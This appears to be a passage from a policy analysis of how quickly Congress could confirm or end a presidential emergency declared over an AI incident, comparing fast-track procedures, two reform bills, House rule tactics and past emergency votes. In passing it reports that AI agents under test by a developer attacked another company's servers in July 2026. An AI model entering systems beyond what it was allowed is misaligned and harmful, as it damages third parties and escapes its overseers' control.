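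The duty would be easier to enforce against the head of an agency. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use reasons outside its statute to refuse to judge whether greenhouse gases endangered the public. But the petition behind the case dated from 1999, and the agency did not find that the gases were a danger until December 2009. Congress could shorten the wait by requiring a written answer within a few days. A court could then order the official to answer, but generally not to find an emergency, and the President could press the official to say no. Congress also cannot give the job to an officer it controls, because in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court barred such officers from executing the laws.

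A statute could avoid the need for a finding by directly requiring developers to act, for instance by stopping a test as soon as its agents enter another company's systems. That would be ordinary regulation, and it would have to be in force before the incident. The executive would still decide how strictly to enforce it.

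## The steps of a confirming vote, counted in days

A resolution to confirm an emergency would have to get through a committee and a floor vote in one chamber and then the other before it reached the President. The fast-track procedures that Congress has written for ending emergencies and withdrawing troops are the best guide to the timing. The main ones allow up to 36 days, or 48 if the chambers pass different texts. Congress has been both much quicker and much slower than this, because each chamber can set the schedule aside.

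### From the finding to the signature

Under the National Emergencies Act, the President must send a declaration to Congress immediately. Any member can then introduce a resolution, and doing so takes a day at most if the chamber is sitting. The later steps, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), give more people a chance to cause delay.

Each chamber sends the resolution to a committee, which has 15 calendar days to report it back, counted from the day after it arrives. A hostile chair can use all 15. In the House, the choice of committee depends on the powers the President has invoked. The Foreign Affairs Committee takes emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on threats from abroad, and the Transportation Committee takes the rest. The Senate chooses by subject, and has used its Armed Services Committee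 for the border emergency and its Finance Committee for COVID-19. An AI emergency that drew on several statutes could plausibly go to any of these committees, so a new law would do well to name one.

**Discharge.** If a Senate committee misses the deadline, it loses the resolution automatically. In the House, a member must move to discharge the committee, and the motion gets 20 minutes of debate and needs a majority vote. A majority can also table the motion, which defeats it without a vote on the emergency. The House voted 200-198 to table the motion on H.J.Res. 117, a resolution to end an emergency declared in July 2025, according to congress.wiki.

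The floor vote should come within three calendar days of the committee's report. In the House, the leadership usually brings up a resolution under a special rule, a separate resolution that sets the terms of debate and needs a majority to pass. In the Senate, the emergency resolution becomes the pending business at once, so opponents cannot filibuster the motion to take it up. The War Powers Resolution has an identical three-day clause, which the Senate has read to mean a vote after 72 hours, whether or not the chamber is sitting. Without such a clause, supporters might need sixty votes twice, once to take up the resolution and once to end debate on it. Each attempt requires a wait before the vote and allows up to 30 hours of debate afterwards, so a minority that loses both votes can still use up most of a week.

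**Second chamber.** The other chamber then has its own 15 days in committee and three days on the floor.

**Reconciliation.** If the chambers pass different texts, a conference committee of members from both has six days to agree on one, and the chambers then have six more days to vote on it. The chambers must appoint their negotiators "promptly", but the Act sets no deadline for this step, which may need sixty votes in the Senate. There is also no time limit if the chambers send amendments back and forth instead of using a conference committee.

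Amendments can also take a resolution off the fast track. In 2019 the House added a provision on anti-Semitism to a resolution on the war in Yemen. The Senate's parliamentarian reportedly found the addition unrelated, so the resolution lost its fast-track status and the Senate had to pass its own version. A member who wanted to delay a vote on an AI emergency could propose an irrelevant amendment that colleagues would find awkward to oppose. A statute can prevent this by fixing the wording of the resolution in advance.

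**Signature.** The President has ten days to act, not counting Sundays. President Trump vetoed the border resolution of March 2019 the day after the Senate passed it. President Biden signed the COVID-19 resolution in 2023 twelve days after the Senate vote. Signing a confirming resolution should take only hours.

### The schedules in existing law

Section 202 of the National Emergencies Act copies its timetable from section 7 of the War Powers Resolution, which covers concurrent resolutions to withdraw forces. The longest path under either is:

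(15 + 3) + (15 + 3) = 36 days

A conference adds 6 + 6 = 12 days, for a total of 48, plus however long the chambers take to appoint negotiators. If Congress had introduced a resolution on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the 36 days would have ended on 26 August, the day METR and Redwood Research published their analysis of why the agents did it. Congress would have had better evidence by then, but it would have been too late to decide whether to stop similar tests in July.

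Either chamber can extend most of these deadlines by a recorded vote, and the Act has no penalty for missing them. Anderson describes how House Republican leaders postponed a vote on the Iran resolution on 20 May 2026, apparently because it might pass. The House adopted it two weeks later, and the Senate took another 20 days.

Section 6 of the War Powers Resolution is a closer model for confirmation, because it speeds up a vote to authorize a war that the President has already begun. The U.S. Code's *Congressional priority procedures for joint resolution or bill* counts its deadlines back from the end of the 60 days for which the President may fight without authorization. A member must introduce the measure at least 30 days before the period ends. The first chamber's committee must report at least 24 days before the end, and the second's at least 14. Each chamber has three days to vote. A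 conference must finish four days before the end, and both chambers must vote on its report by the last day.

A measure introduced at the last permitted moment therefore has six days in its first committee instead of 15, and the whole process, including a conference, fits into 30 days. Counting backwards suits a confirmation rule because everybody can see whether the vote will come before the powers run out. But a member who introduces the measure 29 days before the end gets no fast track under this section.

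Section 1546a of title 50 gives the Senate a fast track for joint resolutions to withdraw forces. After ten days, a senator can move to discharge the committee, with limited debate, and then bring the resolution to the floor by a motion that can't be debated. The Senate used this route on 19 May 2026 to discharge a resolution on Iran by a vote of 50-47. House leaders can leave such a resolution in committee indefinitely, and if they could do the same with a confirming resolution, they could prevent the vote.

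| Procedure | Vote it speeds up | Time in first committee | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, section 202 | Ending an emergency | 15 days | Vote within 3 days; the same again in the second chamber; 36 days in all |
| War Powers Resolution, section 7 | Withdrawing forces by concurrent resolution | 15 days | As above |
| War Powers Resolution, section 6 | Authorizing a war already begun | 6 days, if introduced as late as allowed | Both chambers finish within 30 days, including any conference |
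| Section 1546a, Senate only | Withdrawing forces by joint resolution | 10 days | A senator may force the issue; no deadline for the House |

By early 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end national emergencies. Congress had acted in some way on 13 of them, but according to the Congressional Research Service, none had gone through all the statutory steps. The chambers made their own arrangements each time. The second border resolution of 2019 took 17 days from its introduction on 10 September to its passage by both chambers.

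### The one-day route

Congress can complete every stage in a day if almost everybody agrees. In the Senate, a member asks for unanimous consent to take up and pass the resolution, and it passes if nobody objects. The House equivalent is suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote, as a veto override does. The Speaker must also agree to recognize the member who makes the motion.

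Congress has passed major laws this quickly, but a designer cannot rely on it. One senator can block unanimous consent, and an order against an AI company would affect an employer, donors and voters in some senator's state. A House majority short of two-thirds can still act quickly under a special rule, normally the day after the Rules Committee reports it. In September 2019, the House passed the Senate's border resolution two days after receiving it.

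Unanimous consent is more often a way to agree on a timetable. On 17 September 2025 the Senate scheduled a debate for 8 October, three weeks later, on a resolution to end President Trump's energy emergency. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia, one of its sponsors, said in the Congressional Record's *Terminating the National Emergency Declared with Respect to Energy* (2025) that even one senator in the minority can secure a vote that nobody can filibuster. Senators have little reason to refuse a convenient date when they could otherwise be forced to vote on an inconvenient one. Although the Senate seldom follows the fast track to the end, it is useful because without it a senator who wanted delay could object to any timetable.

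### Two bills that would require approval

Two House bills would amend the National Emergencies Act to require Congress to confirm emergencies. Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (H.R. 3908) in June 2025. On 20 August 2026, Cohen and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, reintroduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). An earlier version cleared a House committee in September 2024, according to the Office of Congressman Steve Cohen.

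Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency lapses after 30 calendar days unless a joint resolution approving it has become law, so the 30 days must include time for the President to sign it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued at the 2024 Senate hearing *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* that this approach gives Presidents flexibility right after a crisis, when they need it most, and still lets Congress act against abuse.

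The Act's procedure is quicker than the existing one. A committee can hold the resolution for at most ten days. The Senate can then take it up at any time, with up to four hours of debate on whether to do so and ten hours on the resolution itself. The House can take it up from the third legislative day after the committee stage and debate it for two hours. The second chamber to act does not send the resolution to committee. If both chambers are sitting normally and a member introduces the resolution on the first day, the final vote should come around day 18, which leaves perhaps twelve days for delays.

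If the same rules had applied to the export controls on Anthropic's models, and a member had introduced a resolution on Monday 15 June, the House committee would have had until 25 June. With a four-day working week, the House could have voted on 1 July, the day after the government withdrew the order. Leaders who favored a vote could have moved faster, but the Act does not guarantee an earlier vote.

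The bill usefully lets members strike powers from the list they are approving, or restore them, but the two chambers may then approve different lists, and the bill sets no deadline for settling the difference. In the House, a failed motion to take up the resolution cannot be repeated, so a vote held while many supporters are absent could end an emergency that a majority wanted to keep.

Under both bills, if Congress does not approve an emergency in time, the same President may not declare another over the same circumstances for the rest of the term. This stops a President from renewing a rejected emergency every month. But a resolution can also fail because the House was away or a dispute over wording ran too long, and the danger may grow afterwards. It would also be hard to say whether a second jailbreak of the same model, or a similar attack by another company's agents, was a new circumstance.

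H.R. 3908 differs mainly in how it counts days. An emergency lasts for 20 "session days" in the Senate and 20 "legislative days" in the House. A House committee has seven legislative days and a Senate committee ten calendar days. When one chamber has passed a resolution, the other votes on the same text, which largely avoids the need for a conference. The bill also bars the House from taking up a separate resolution on the President's choice of powers until the approval of the emergency itself has become law. This would separate the question of whether there is an emergency from the question of which powers the President may use, but it would require a second resolution to go through both chambers and to the President.

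H.R. 3908 leaves most emergencies that rest only on IEEPA under the current rules. That exception would matter for AI because a President who wanted to restrict foreign access to a model might well use IEEPA, and Congress would then have to override a veto to end the emergency.

### How long twenty session days can last

Unlike calendar days, session days pass only when Congress meets, so the length of a deadline counted in session days depends on the chambers' timetables, which can be very irregular. The House held no votes between 19 September and 12 November 2025, a gap of 54 days that covered the whole of a government shutdown.

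Suppose a President had declared an AI emergency under H.R. 3908 on 19 September 2025. If only working days count, the House's first day would have been 12 November. If the House then worked four days a week, with breaks for Thanksgiving and Christmas, its twentieth day would have fallen in early January 2026, about 110 days after the declaration.

But days when the House is away may count too. The Constitution forbids either chamber to adjourn for more than three days without the other's consent, so an absent House holds pro forma sessions, which last a few minutes and normally include no business. In House practice, a legislative day runs from one opening of the chamber to its next adjournment, and a pro forma session ordinarily makes one. At two sessions a week, about 15 of the 20 days would have passed with almost no members in Washington. The emergency would have lapsed around 20 November,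 after some 60 days, and the House would have had about a week to vote.

The Senate kept meeting during the government shutdown, so it was able to debate the energy emergency on 8 October. Its 20 session days would have run out around the end of October, roughly 40 days after the declaration. H.R. 3908 defines neither kind of day, and doesn't specify which chamber's count ends the emergency when the two differ. The 20 days could therefore last about 40, 60 or 110 calendar days, and a company under a shutdown order would not know when it could stop obeying.

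The choice of unit also affects who gains when Congress is absent. If only Congress's working days count, a majority that supports the President can prolong an emergency by staying at home, whereas counting calendar days lets an opposing majority end one the same way. Calendar days seem safer because the President can call Congress back and ask for a vote, and opponents of an emergency have no similar power.

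A deadline set in calendar days can still expire during a recess. In September 2022 Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas introduced a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. The committee's 15 days ran out on 7 October, when the Senate was in recess. The Senate returned on 14 November and passed the resolution the next day, 54 days after its introduction. The ARTICLE ONE Act uses both calendar days and legislative days. The emergency lapses after 30 calendar days, but House members cannot demand a vote until the third legislative day after the committee stage. If the House recessed for three weeks at the wrong moment and pro forma sessions did not count as legislative days, the emergency powers would end before any member could demand a vote.

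### How the House stopped its own clock

The Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules. A fast-track procedure in a statute is in effect one of those rules, so a chamber can change or suspend it without the other chamber or the President. Both bills state this in nearly the same words.

In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drugs and migration and used them to impose tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. Representative Gregory Meeks introduced H.J.Res. 72 on 6 March to end the emergency concerning Canada. The committee's 15 days should have ended on 21 March. But the week after he introduced it, the House adopted a special rule for a government funding bill, to which Republican leaders had added a sentence about how days are counted. National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* quotes the sentence, which said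 that no day for the rest of the year's session would "constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of section 202. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explained that a committee can hold a resolution indefinitely if its fifteenth day never arrives.

The House used the device again in April to protect the emergency behind Trump's worldwide tariffs, this time until 30 September. In September it tried a plainer version, which suspended section 202 for these emergencies until 31 March 2026. The Washington Times (2025) reported that six Republicans initially voted against the rule, enough to defeat it. Leaders held the vote open until three of the six switched in return for an earlier end date. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) and the National Taxpayers Union give that date as 31 January, while Roll Call's *House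 rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) gives 31 December.

On 10 February 2026 the leadership asked for another extension, to 31 July. The House rejected it 214-217, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Three Republicans, Don Bacon, Kevin Kiley and Thomas Massie, joined every Democrat who voted. Kiley complained in a speech two days later that the rule would "legislate a fiction that a day is not a day". Minutes after the vote, the House agreed without objection to let H.J.Res. 72 come to the floor. It passed 219-211 the next evening, with six Republicans in favor and one Democrat, Jared Golden of Maine, against. On 12 February the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *HJRes72*.

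H.J.Res. 72 took 342 days to reach a House vote, which the Act schedules within 18 days. The vote came one day after the leadership lost control of the rules.

Democrats had done much the same when they ran the House. In 2019 they passed their first resolution against the border emergency in four days, and they used the same special rule to switch off the fast track for any later ones. In June 2021 they switched it off for Arizona Representative Paul Gosar's resolution against the COVID-19 emergency. Gosar introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House had to adopt a broader rule that covered both. The Senate voted 48-47 in March 2022 to end that emergency, but the House took no action.

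These devices hid an unpopular choice, because members who voted on a rule for funding the government or debating crime bills could deny that they had voted for tariffs. The same could happen with an AI emergency, especially if members found the subject technical and the vote risky.

House leaders of both parties disabled the fast-track procedure to keep an emergency in force. Under a confirmation rule, the same tactic would end the emergency, so only opponents of the emergency would have a motive to use it.

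This protection depends on where a statute puts its deadline. Both bills put the expiry of the powers in section 202 and the voting steps in section 203, and they declare only section 203 to be an exercise of the chambers' power over their rules. The House could therefore rewrite the steps, but it could not by itself postpone the expiry under the ARTICLE ONE Act, because a House rule cannot change the date on which a law ends the President's power. H.R. 3908 is more vulnerable because it sets the expiry in the House's own legislative days. A majority friendly to the President might adopt a rule that days in October are not legislative days and claim that the emergency had been extended. A court should reject that claim under *INS v. Chadha*, but the lawsuit could outlast the emergency. Drafters can avoid this problem by using calendar days.

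### Getting the members into the room

However fast the timetable, the Constitution requires a quorum, a majority of each chamber, to do business. Both chambers presume a quorum is present unless someone challenges it, so a handful of members can pass a measure that nobody opposes. But a single member who objects can force the leaders to bring the others back.

Neither chamber lets members cast floor votes remotely. Between May 2020 and January 2023 the House allowed proxy voting, in which an absent member had a colleague in the chamber cast their vote as instructed, but the Senate never adopted it. An AI emergency that grounded flights or disrupted communications could therefore delay the confirming vote. Since 2005 the House has had a procedure for working with fewer members after a catastrophe, but it requires repeated attempts to assemble a normal quorum over about four days, and some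 scholars doubt that it is constitutional.

Recalling Congress from recess is simpler, but it depends on officials choosing to do it. The Constitution lets the President summon both chambers on "extraordinary Occasions", a power last used by Harry Truman in 1948. The ARTICLE ONE Act adds a second route for emergencies declared while Congress is away for more than three days. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader must call members back, but only if they think the public interest warrants it and both minority leaders agree. Any of the four could therefore block a recall, and one who opposed the emergency could do so until it expired. A statute could instead recall both chambers automatically, for example on the fifth day after a finding.

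Under the Act, if an armed attack or another national emergency leaves Congress "physically unable to convene", the 30 days start only when Congress first meets. The President could otherwise lose emergency powers in the middle of a disaster because nobody could vote to keep them. But the exception leaves the powers with no end date while the disruption lasts, and the bill does not specify who decides whether Congress is unable to meet. A cyberattack that closed airports for a week would be a hard case, since some members could drive to Washington and others could not.

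## How fast legislatures have acted in emergencies

Congress has approved emergency measures within hours of a President's request, but in some of its fastest votes, members could not check what they were approving. Most of the well-known cases took two or three days. The bank rescue of 2008, which many members disliked, took almost two weeks and two attempts.

The table gives the time to the final vote, counted both from the event or official finding that began the emergency and from the executive's request for approval. A dash means the executive made no separate request.

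| Case | Event or finding | Final vote | Time from event | Time from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank closure, 1933 | 6 March: President Roosevelt closes the banks | 9 March, about 7:30 p.m. | 3 days | A few hours |
| US war with Japan, 1941 | 7 December: attack on Pearl Harbor | 8 December, about 1:10 p.m. | Just under 24 hours | About 40 minutes |
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | 4 August: reported second attack on US ships | 7 August | 3 days | 2 days |
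| US authorization of force, 2001 | 11 September: terrorist attacks | 14 September | 3 days | 2 days |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | 15 September: Lehman Brothers fails | 3 October | 18 days | 13 days |
| Kansas, COVID-19, 2020 | 12 March: governor declares an emergency | 19 March | 7 days | – |
| Michigan, COVID-19, 2020 | 10 March: governor declares an emergency | 7 April | 28 days | 6 days |
| Canada, convoy protests, 2022 | 14 February: cabinet declares an emergency | 21 February in the Commons, none in the Senate | 7 days | 5 days |
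| South Korea, martial law, 2024 | 3 December, about 10:30 p.m.: President Yoon declares martial law | 4 December, about 1 a.m. | 2½ hours | – |

Congress's 1941 vote to declare war on Japan was the simplest, because nobody doubted that Japan had attacked and the resolution was a few lines long. The Senate passed it 82-0 and the House 388-1.

In 2001 Congress spent two days negotiating over a White House draft that would have let the President use force to prevent any future terrorism or aggression. The final text covered only those who had carried out the attacks of 11 September or harbored the attackers. But it let the President determine who they were, and later administrations used it against groups that did not exist in 2001.

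### 1933: a bill that few members had read

Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933 during a run on the banks. On 5 March he called Congress into special session, and early the next morning he closed every bank in the country through 9 March. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law and a doubtful basis for closing banks in peacetime.

Congress met at noon on 9 March 1933. According to the Congressional Record (1933), the House first had to elect a Speaker and settle a dispute over a seat from Maine. It then agreed to debate the banking bill for 40 minutes without amendments. The Republican leader, Bertrand Snell, noted that the bill was not in print but urged his party to let it through, saying "The house is burning down". Louis McFadden, who controlled the opposition's debating time, said he had learned what was in the bill when the clerk read it aloud. According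 to HeinOnline's *A New Deal on Banking Reform* (2023), Roosevelt had been correcting the draft until noon, and the House passed the bill at about four o'clock without a recorded vote.

The Senate passed the bill 73-7 that evening. Senator Duncan Fletcher, who managed it, argued that the President's order closing the banks would expire at midnight and that Congress should make it safe for them to open the next day. Roosevelt signed the bill at 8:30 and two hours later extended the closure until further notice (Financial History, 2023). The midnight deadline was therefore less firm than it had seemed, but without the Act he could have extended the closure only on the doubtful authority he had used to begin it.

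The first section of the Act "approved and confirmed" the orders the President had issued under the 1917 law since 4 March. It covered orders "heretofore or hereafter taken", so members also approved orders he had not yet written. The Act set no date for the emergency to end. The Cato Institute's *Emergency Powers* (2022) recounts that a Senate committee found the emergency still in effect forty years later.

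The haste also left a gap in the bill. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana warned that it would reopen big banks and ruin small state-chartered ones, but the Senate rejected his amendment to protect them. Two days later, with the banks still shut, Senator Arthur Robinson of Indiana called the law "half-baked", and New York's legislature asked Congress to change it. Because Congress had stayed in session, it could repair the law quickly, and on 24 March it passed a further act that let the Federal Reserve banks lend directly to state banks.

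Still, the Act largely worked. Greene reports in *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* that the public had withdrawn $1.78 billion in the four weeks before the vote and returned about two-thirds of it by the end of March. Treasury officials who understood the problem had already drafted much of the text under the previous President, Herbert Hoover. The members who voted for it could see for themselves that the banks were closed, and in effect had to trust those officials and a popular new President only about the remedy.

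### 1964: an attack that did not happen

The Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964 was short and clear, but the facts behind it were wrong. North Vietnamese boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August. On the evening of 4 August, President Lyndon Johnson said on television that there had been a second attack. The next morning a senator introduced the resolution, which let the President "take all necessary measures" against attacks on US forces and further aggression. DocsTeach's *Tonkin Resolution* notes that Congress did not amend the wording.

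The House held no hearings and passed the resolution 416-0 after forty minutes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*. The Senate debated it for eight hours and forty minutes over two days and passed it 88-2. Both chambers voted on 7 August, though another Council article dates the House vote to 6 August.

The second attack almost certainly never took place. The *Maddox*'s task group commander warned within hours that many of the reported torpedoes were doubtful, and asked for a full evaluation before any further action. The Miller Center's *The Tonkin Gulf Resolution* says that by the time Johnson signed the resolution on 10 August, several senior officials, and probably Johnson himself, had concluded that there had likely been no second attack. A study by a National Security Agency historian, declassified in 2005, reached the same conclusion.

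The first attack was real, but the administration misleadingly described it as unprovoked. On the night of 30 July, South Vietnamese commandos had raided two North Vietnamese islands in an operation organized by the US military. At a closed hearing on 6 August, Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon asked whether there was a connection with the raids. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, answered that the Navy had played no part in such actions and knew of none. The destroyer did report that it had been unaware of the raid, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* reports that McNamara had told Johnson privately that "there's no question" the operation had triggered the first attack.

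Waiting a week would have helped Congress only if officials had shared their doubts. They already had the commander's warning when Congress voted, and a member who asked the right question before the vote received a misleading answer. A confirmation rule for AI emergencies therefore needs both a deadline and a duty to show members the evidence against the finding and tell them of any doubts that arise before the vote.

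The facts about an AI incident could be uncertain in the first days, as they were in June 2026. Few members of Congress could test a jailbreak themselves, so most would depend on officials who wanted the order, a developer who opposed it, and perhaps a competitor who had reported the flaw.

Senators in 1964 also misjudged the scope of the powers they were granting in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. William Fulbright, who steered it through the Senate, assured colleagues that Johnson was not considering sending more troops to South Vietnam, although he admitted that the wording would not prevent it. By early 1969 more than half a million US troops were there. An assurance about how a President intends to use emergency powers gives little protection unless the text limits those powers accordingly. The resolution also had no expiry date. Congress could end it by concurrent resolution, but did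 not repeal it until January 1971.

### 2008: a refusal and a second vote

Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008. On 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend up to $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The proposal would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

Congress spent the next nine days rewriting the proposal. The new version, more than 100 pages long, allowed some court review, set up oversight bodies and released the money in stages. Congress could block the last $350 billion by joint resolution. President George W. Bush, the leaders of both parties in Congress and both main presidential candidates supported the bill. The House rejected it 228-205 on 29 September.

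The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, about 7%. On 1 October the Senate voted 74-25 for a longer version that raised the limit on deposit insurance and added a large package of tax breaks. The House passed it 263-171 on 3 October, after nearly sixty members changed their votes, and Bush signed it that afternoon.

The House's first refusal delayed the rescue by four days. Its effect on markets is harder to isolate, because shares were already falling before the vote, several European banks had needed rescuing that weekend, and the Dow fell about 18% in the week after the bill passed. The extra days did little to improve the rescue itself, because the rejected version already contained most of the useful safeguards. The delay mainly let leaders add benefits that won votes and let members see how the markets reacted.

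A confirmation rule might not allow a second vote. If the House had been voting on whether to keep an AI order in force, a refusal on Monday could have ended the order at once, and a change of mind on Friday might have come too late. The ARTICLE ONE Act carries this risk because it bans repeating a failed House motion. A safer rule would keep the powers in force until the original deadline and let each chamber vote again before then. But leaders could use the remaining days to wear down members who had good reasons to refuse.

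The vote of 29 September also shows that agreement among leaders may not be enough to pass a bill. All 435 House seats were up for election five weeks later, and many voters saw the bill as a gift to the banks that had caused the crisis. An AI shutdown might be similarly unpopular if it took away a tool that millions of people used at work, particularly if the public never saw the danger it prevented.

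### Laws that require a prompt vote

In all these American cases, Congress chose when to act. Laws require some other legislatures to vote soon after an emergency begins, or give their votes an effect that would be unconstitutional for Congress.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. A military decree then banned the National Assembly's activities, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. Yoon also sent soldiers to arrest political leaders and stop lawmakers from voting (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Some members climbed fences to get in (The Korea Economic Daily, 2024), while staff barricaded the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law.

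Article 77 of the South Korean constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it (The Korea Times, 2025). President Yoon lifted martial law at 4:30 a.m., about three hours after the Assembly's vote, according to The Diplomat's *South Korean President Lifts Martial Law, Now Faces Looming Impeachment* (2024). The US Congress could not adopt the same kind of disapproval rule after *INS v. Chadha*, because it gives the president no veto.

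The Assembly could act so quickly partly because it has a single chamber and most of its members were near enough to reach the building at night. The question was also easy, because the constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable emergency, and members knew there was no war. They did not have to approve a complicated order or assess technical evidence. Although the vote was unanimous, the resolution needed a majority of all 300 seats and would have failed if soldiers had kept out 40 of the members who voted.

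**Canada.** In February 2022 protesters against COVID-19 rules were blocking central Ottawa with trucks. On 14 February the cabinet used the Emergencies Act for the first time since Parliament passed it in 1988. This let the government direct banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Section 58 of the *Emergencies Act* (Department of Justice Canada) gives the government seven sitting days to ask both chambers to confirm the emergency. Each chamber must start debating the motion on its next sitting day, and the emergency ends immediately if either rejects it.

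The Canadian government gave the Commons its motion to confirm the emergency on 16 February 2022, and debate began the next day. Leaders canceled Friday's sitting because police were clearing the streets around Parliament. The Commons confirmed the emergency by 185 votes to 151 on Monday 21 February (The Conversation, *Emergencies Act revoked after 10 days of police clampdowns helped end blockades*, 2022). By then the police had largely cleared central Ottawa.

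The Senate did not begin its debate until 22 February. The government revoked the emergency the following afternoon, and senators withdrew the motion without voting, according to the Senate of Canada's *Journals of the Senate* (2022). Routine Proceedings' *Roundup* (2022), a commentary on Canadian politics, argued that the Senate should have returned earlier and debated at the same time as the Commons. That would have made a vote more likely but would not have guaranteed one. Section 58 sets a deadline for starting the debate but not for finishing it, and requires only that the Speaker put the question when the chamber is ready. As long as neither chamber refused to confirm it, the emergency could have lasted its full 30 days.

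In January 2026 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal ruled that the 2022 Emergencies Act declaration had been unreasonable and beyond the government's legal authority, according to JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026). The Commons had taken a week to confirm the declaration. The vote followed party lines, and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had hinted that he would treat a defeat as a loss of confidence. Members who doubted the emergency but did not want an election therefore had a reason to vote yes. Members of the US Congress don't face this pressure, because a President stays in office after losing a vote.

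**United Kingdom.** The British rule is the strictest of the three. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, ministers can make emergency regulations lasting up to 30 days without Parliament's prior consent, but they must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days after that unless both the Commons and the Lords approve them, so, unlike under the Canadian law, the powers end if either chamber fails to vote. If Parliament is due to be away for more than five days after ministers make the regulations, the Act requires its recall within those five days. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire.

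The seven-day rule is untested, because ministers did not use these powers in the Act's first two decades. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, they imposed the lockdown in England, the country's most drastic restrictions in decades, under an older public health law. That law set a longer deadline for approval, 28 days not counting long parliamentary recesses. The lockdown rules took effect on 26 March, and the Commons approved them 39 days later, on 4 May. The government had a legal argument for using the older law, since the 2004 Act is meant for cases in which existing powers are inadequate.

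Some US states have their own confirmation rules, which do not need to copy the federal form of vote because *Chadha* restricts only Congress. In Kansas in 2020, an emergency could last only 15 days unless the legislature ratified it by concurrent resolution, although a council including legislative leaders could extend it once by up to 30 days. The governor declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 12 March, and on 19 March the legislature extended it until 1 May.

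Michigan's emergency management law let a governor's emergency last 28 days without the legislature's approval, and the legislature voted to extend it on the 28th day. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat, had asked for 70 more days, but the Republican legislature granted 23. It declined to extend the emergency again at the end of April.

### What the fast cases had in common

In most cases where Congress acted quickly, the harm was visible, the President wanted a vote, a text was ready, members were in Washington or on their way there, and leaders of both parties agreed to hurry. An AI emergency would probably have some of these advantages, and a statute could provide others.

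Visible harm is the least certain. If AI agents cut off electricity to a large city, everybody would know about the blackout, but it might take weeks to establish that an AI system had caused it, or whose system it was. In July 2026 Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers five days before OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. Members who voted in between could have copied the 2001 text and let the President decide which systems were involved. That would have been quick, but the President could then have extended the power to systems unconnected to the attack.

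Under a confirmation rule, the President would almost certainly ask for confirmation, because the powers would be lost without a vote. The resolution can also be drafted in advance, with blanks for the finding and the order. However, members most need to read the order itself and the evidence for it, which nobody can write beforehand. In 1933, a one-line resolution approving the President's orders would have been easy to print, but it would not have helped members understand the banking plan.

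How quickly members can assemble depends partly on how much notice they get. Roosevelt called Congress back four days before it met, and in 2008 leaders kept members in Washington past their planned departure. If an AI order were issued on a Friday afternoon, as the June order was, many members would be traveling home. The British five-day recall is a reasonable model for bringing members back from a longer recess.

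A statute cannot easily make leaders agree. Fast-track rules let a majority proceed without the minority's leaders, but they take weeks rather than hours. The quick votes of 1933 and 1964 depended on members of both parties giving up their chance to object. An AI order against one company might not get that cooperation, especially if members suspected the President was favoring the company's competitors.

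These cases suggest that a three-day deadline for confirmation would be too short. Congress can meet it when the danger is obvious or when members accept the President's account, but accepting that account was the mistake in 1964. In 2008, about two weeks was enough for Congress to rewrite the proposal, reject it and vote again, but only because leaders gave the subject almost all of their time.

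### The emergencies that got no vote

The table is a biased sample because it contains only famous emergencies on which a legislature voted, so it cannot show how often legislatures fail to vote. The Cato Institute counted 40 national emergencies in force in the United States in 2022, the oldest declared in 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. The National Emergencies Act requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each one, but Congress ignored that duty for decades. Anyone who judged Congress by its votes in 1941 and 2001 would greatly overestimate how quickly it acts in an ordinary case.

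Even a President's urgent request may not produce a vote. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. President Barack Obama blamed the Syrian government and on 31 August asked Congress to authorize strikes against it. Congress was in recess until 9 September. A Senate committee approved a resolution, but support was weak, and leaders postponed the floor vote when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Neither chamber ever voted on the request. In Britain, Prime Minister David Cameron recalled the Commons from its summer break, and it rejected military action by 285-272 on 29 August, eight days after the attack. The vote was politically binding but had no legal force.

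Congress's hesitation over Syria in 2013 may be a better guide to an AI emergency than its response to Pearl Harbor. The harm in Syria was terrible, but the victims were not Americans. The evidence came largely from intelligence agencies, and many members remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier. Congress could hesitate in the same way over an AI incident that harmed one company or happened abroad.

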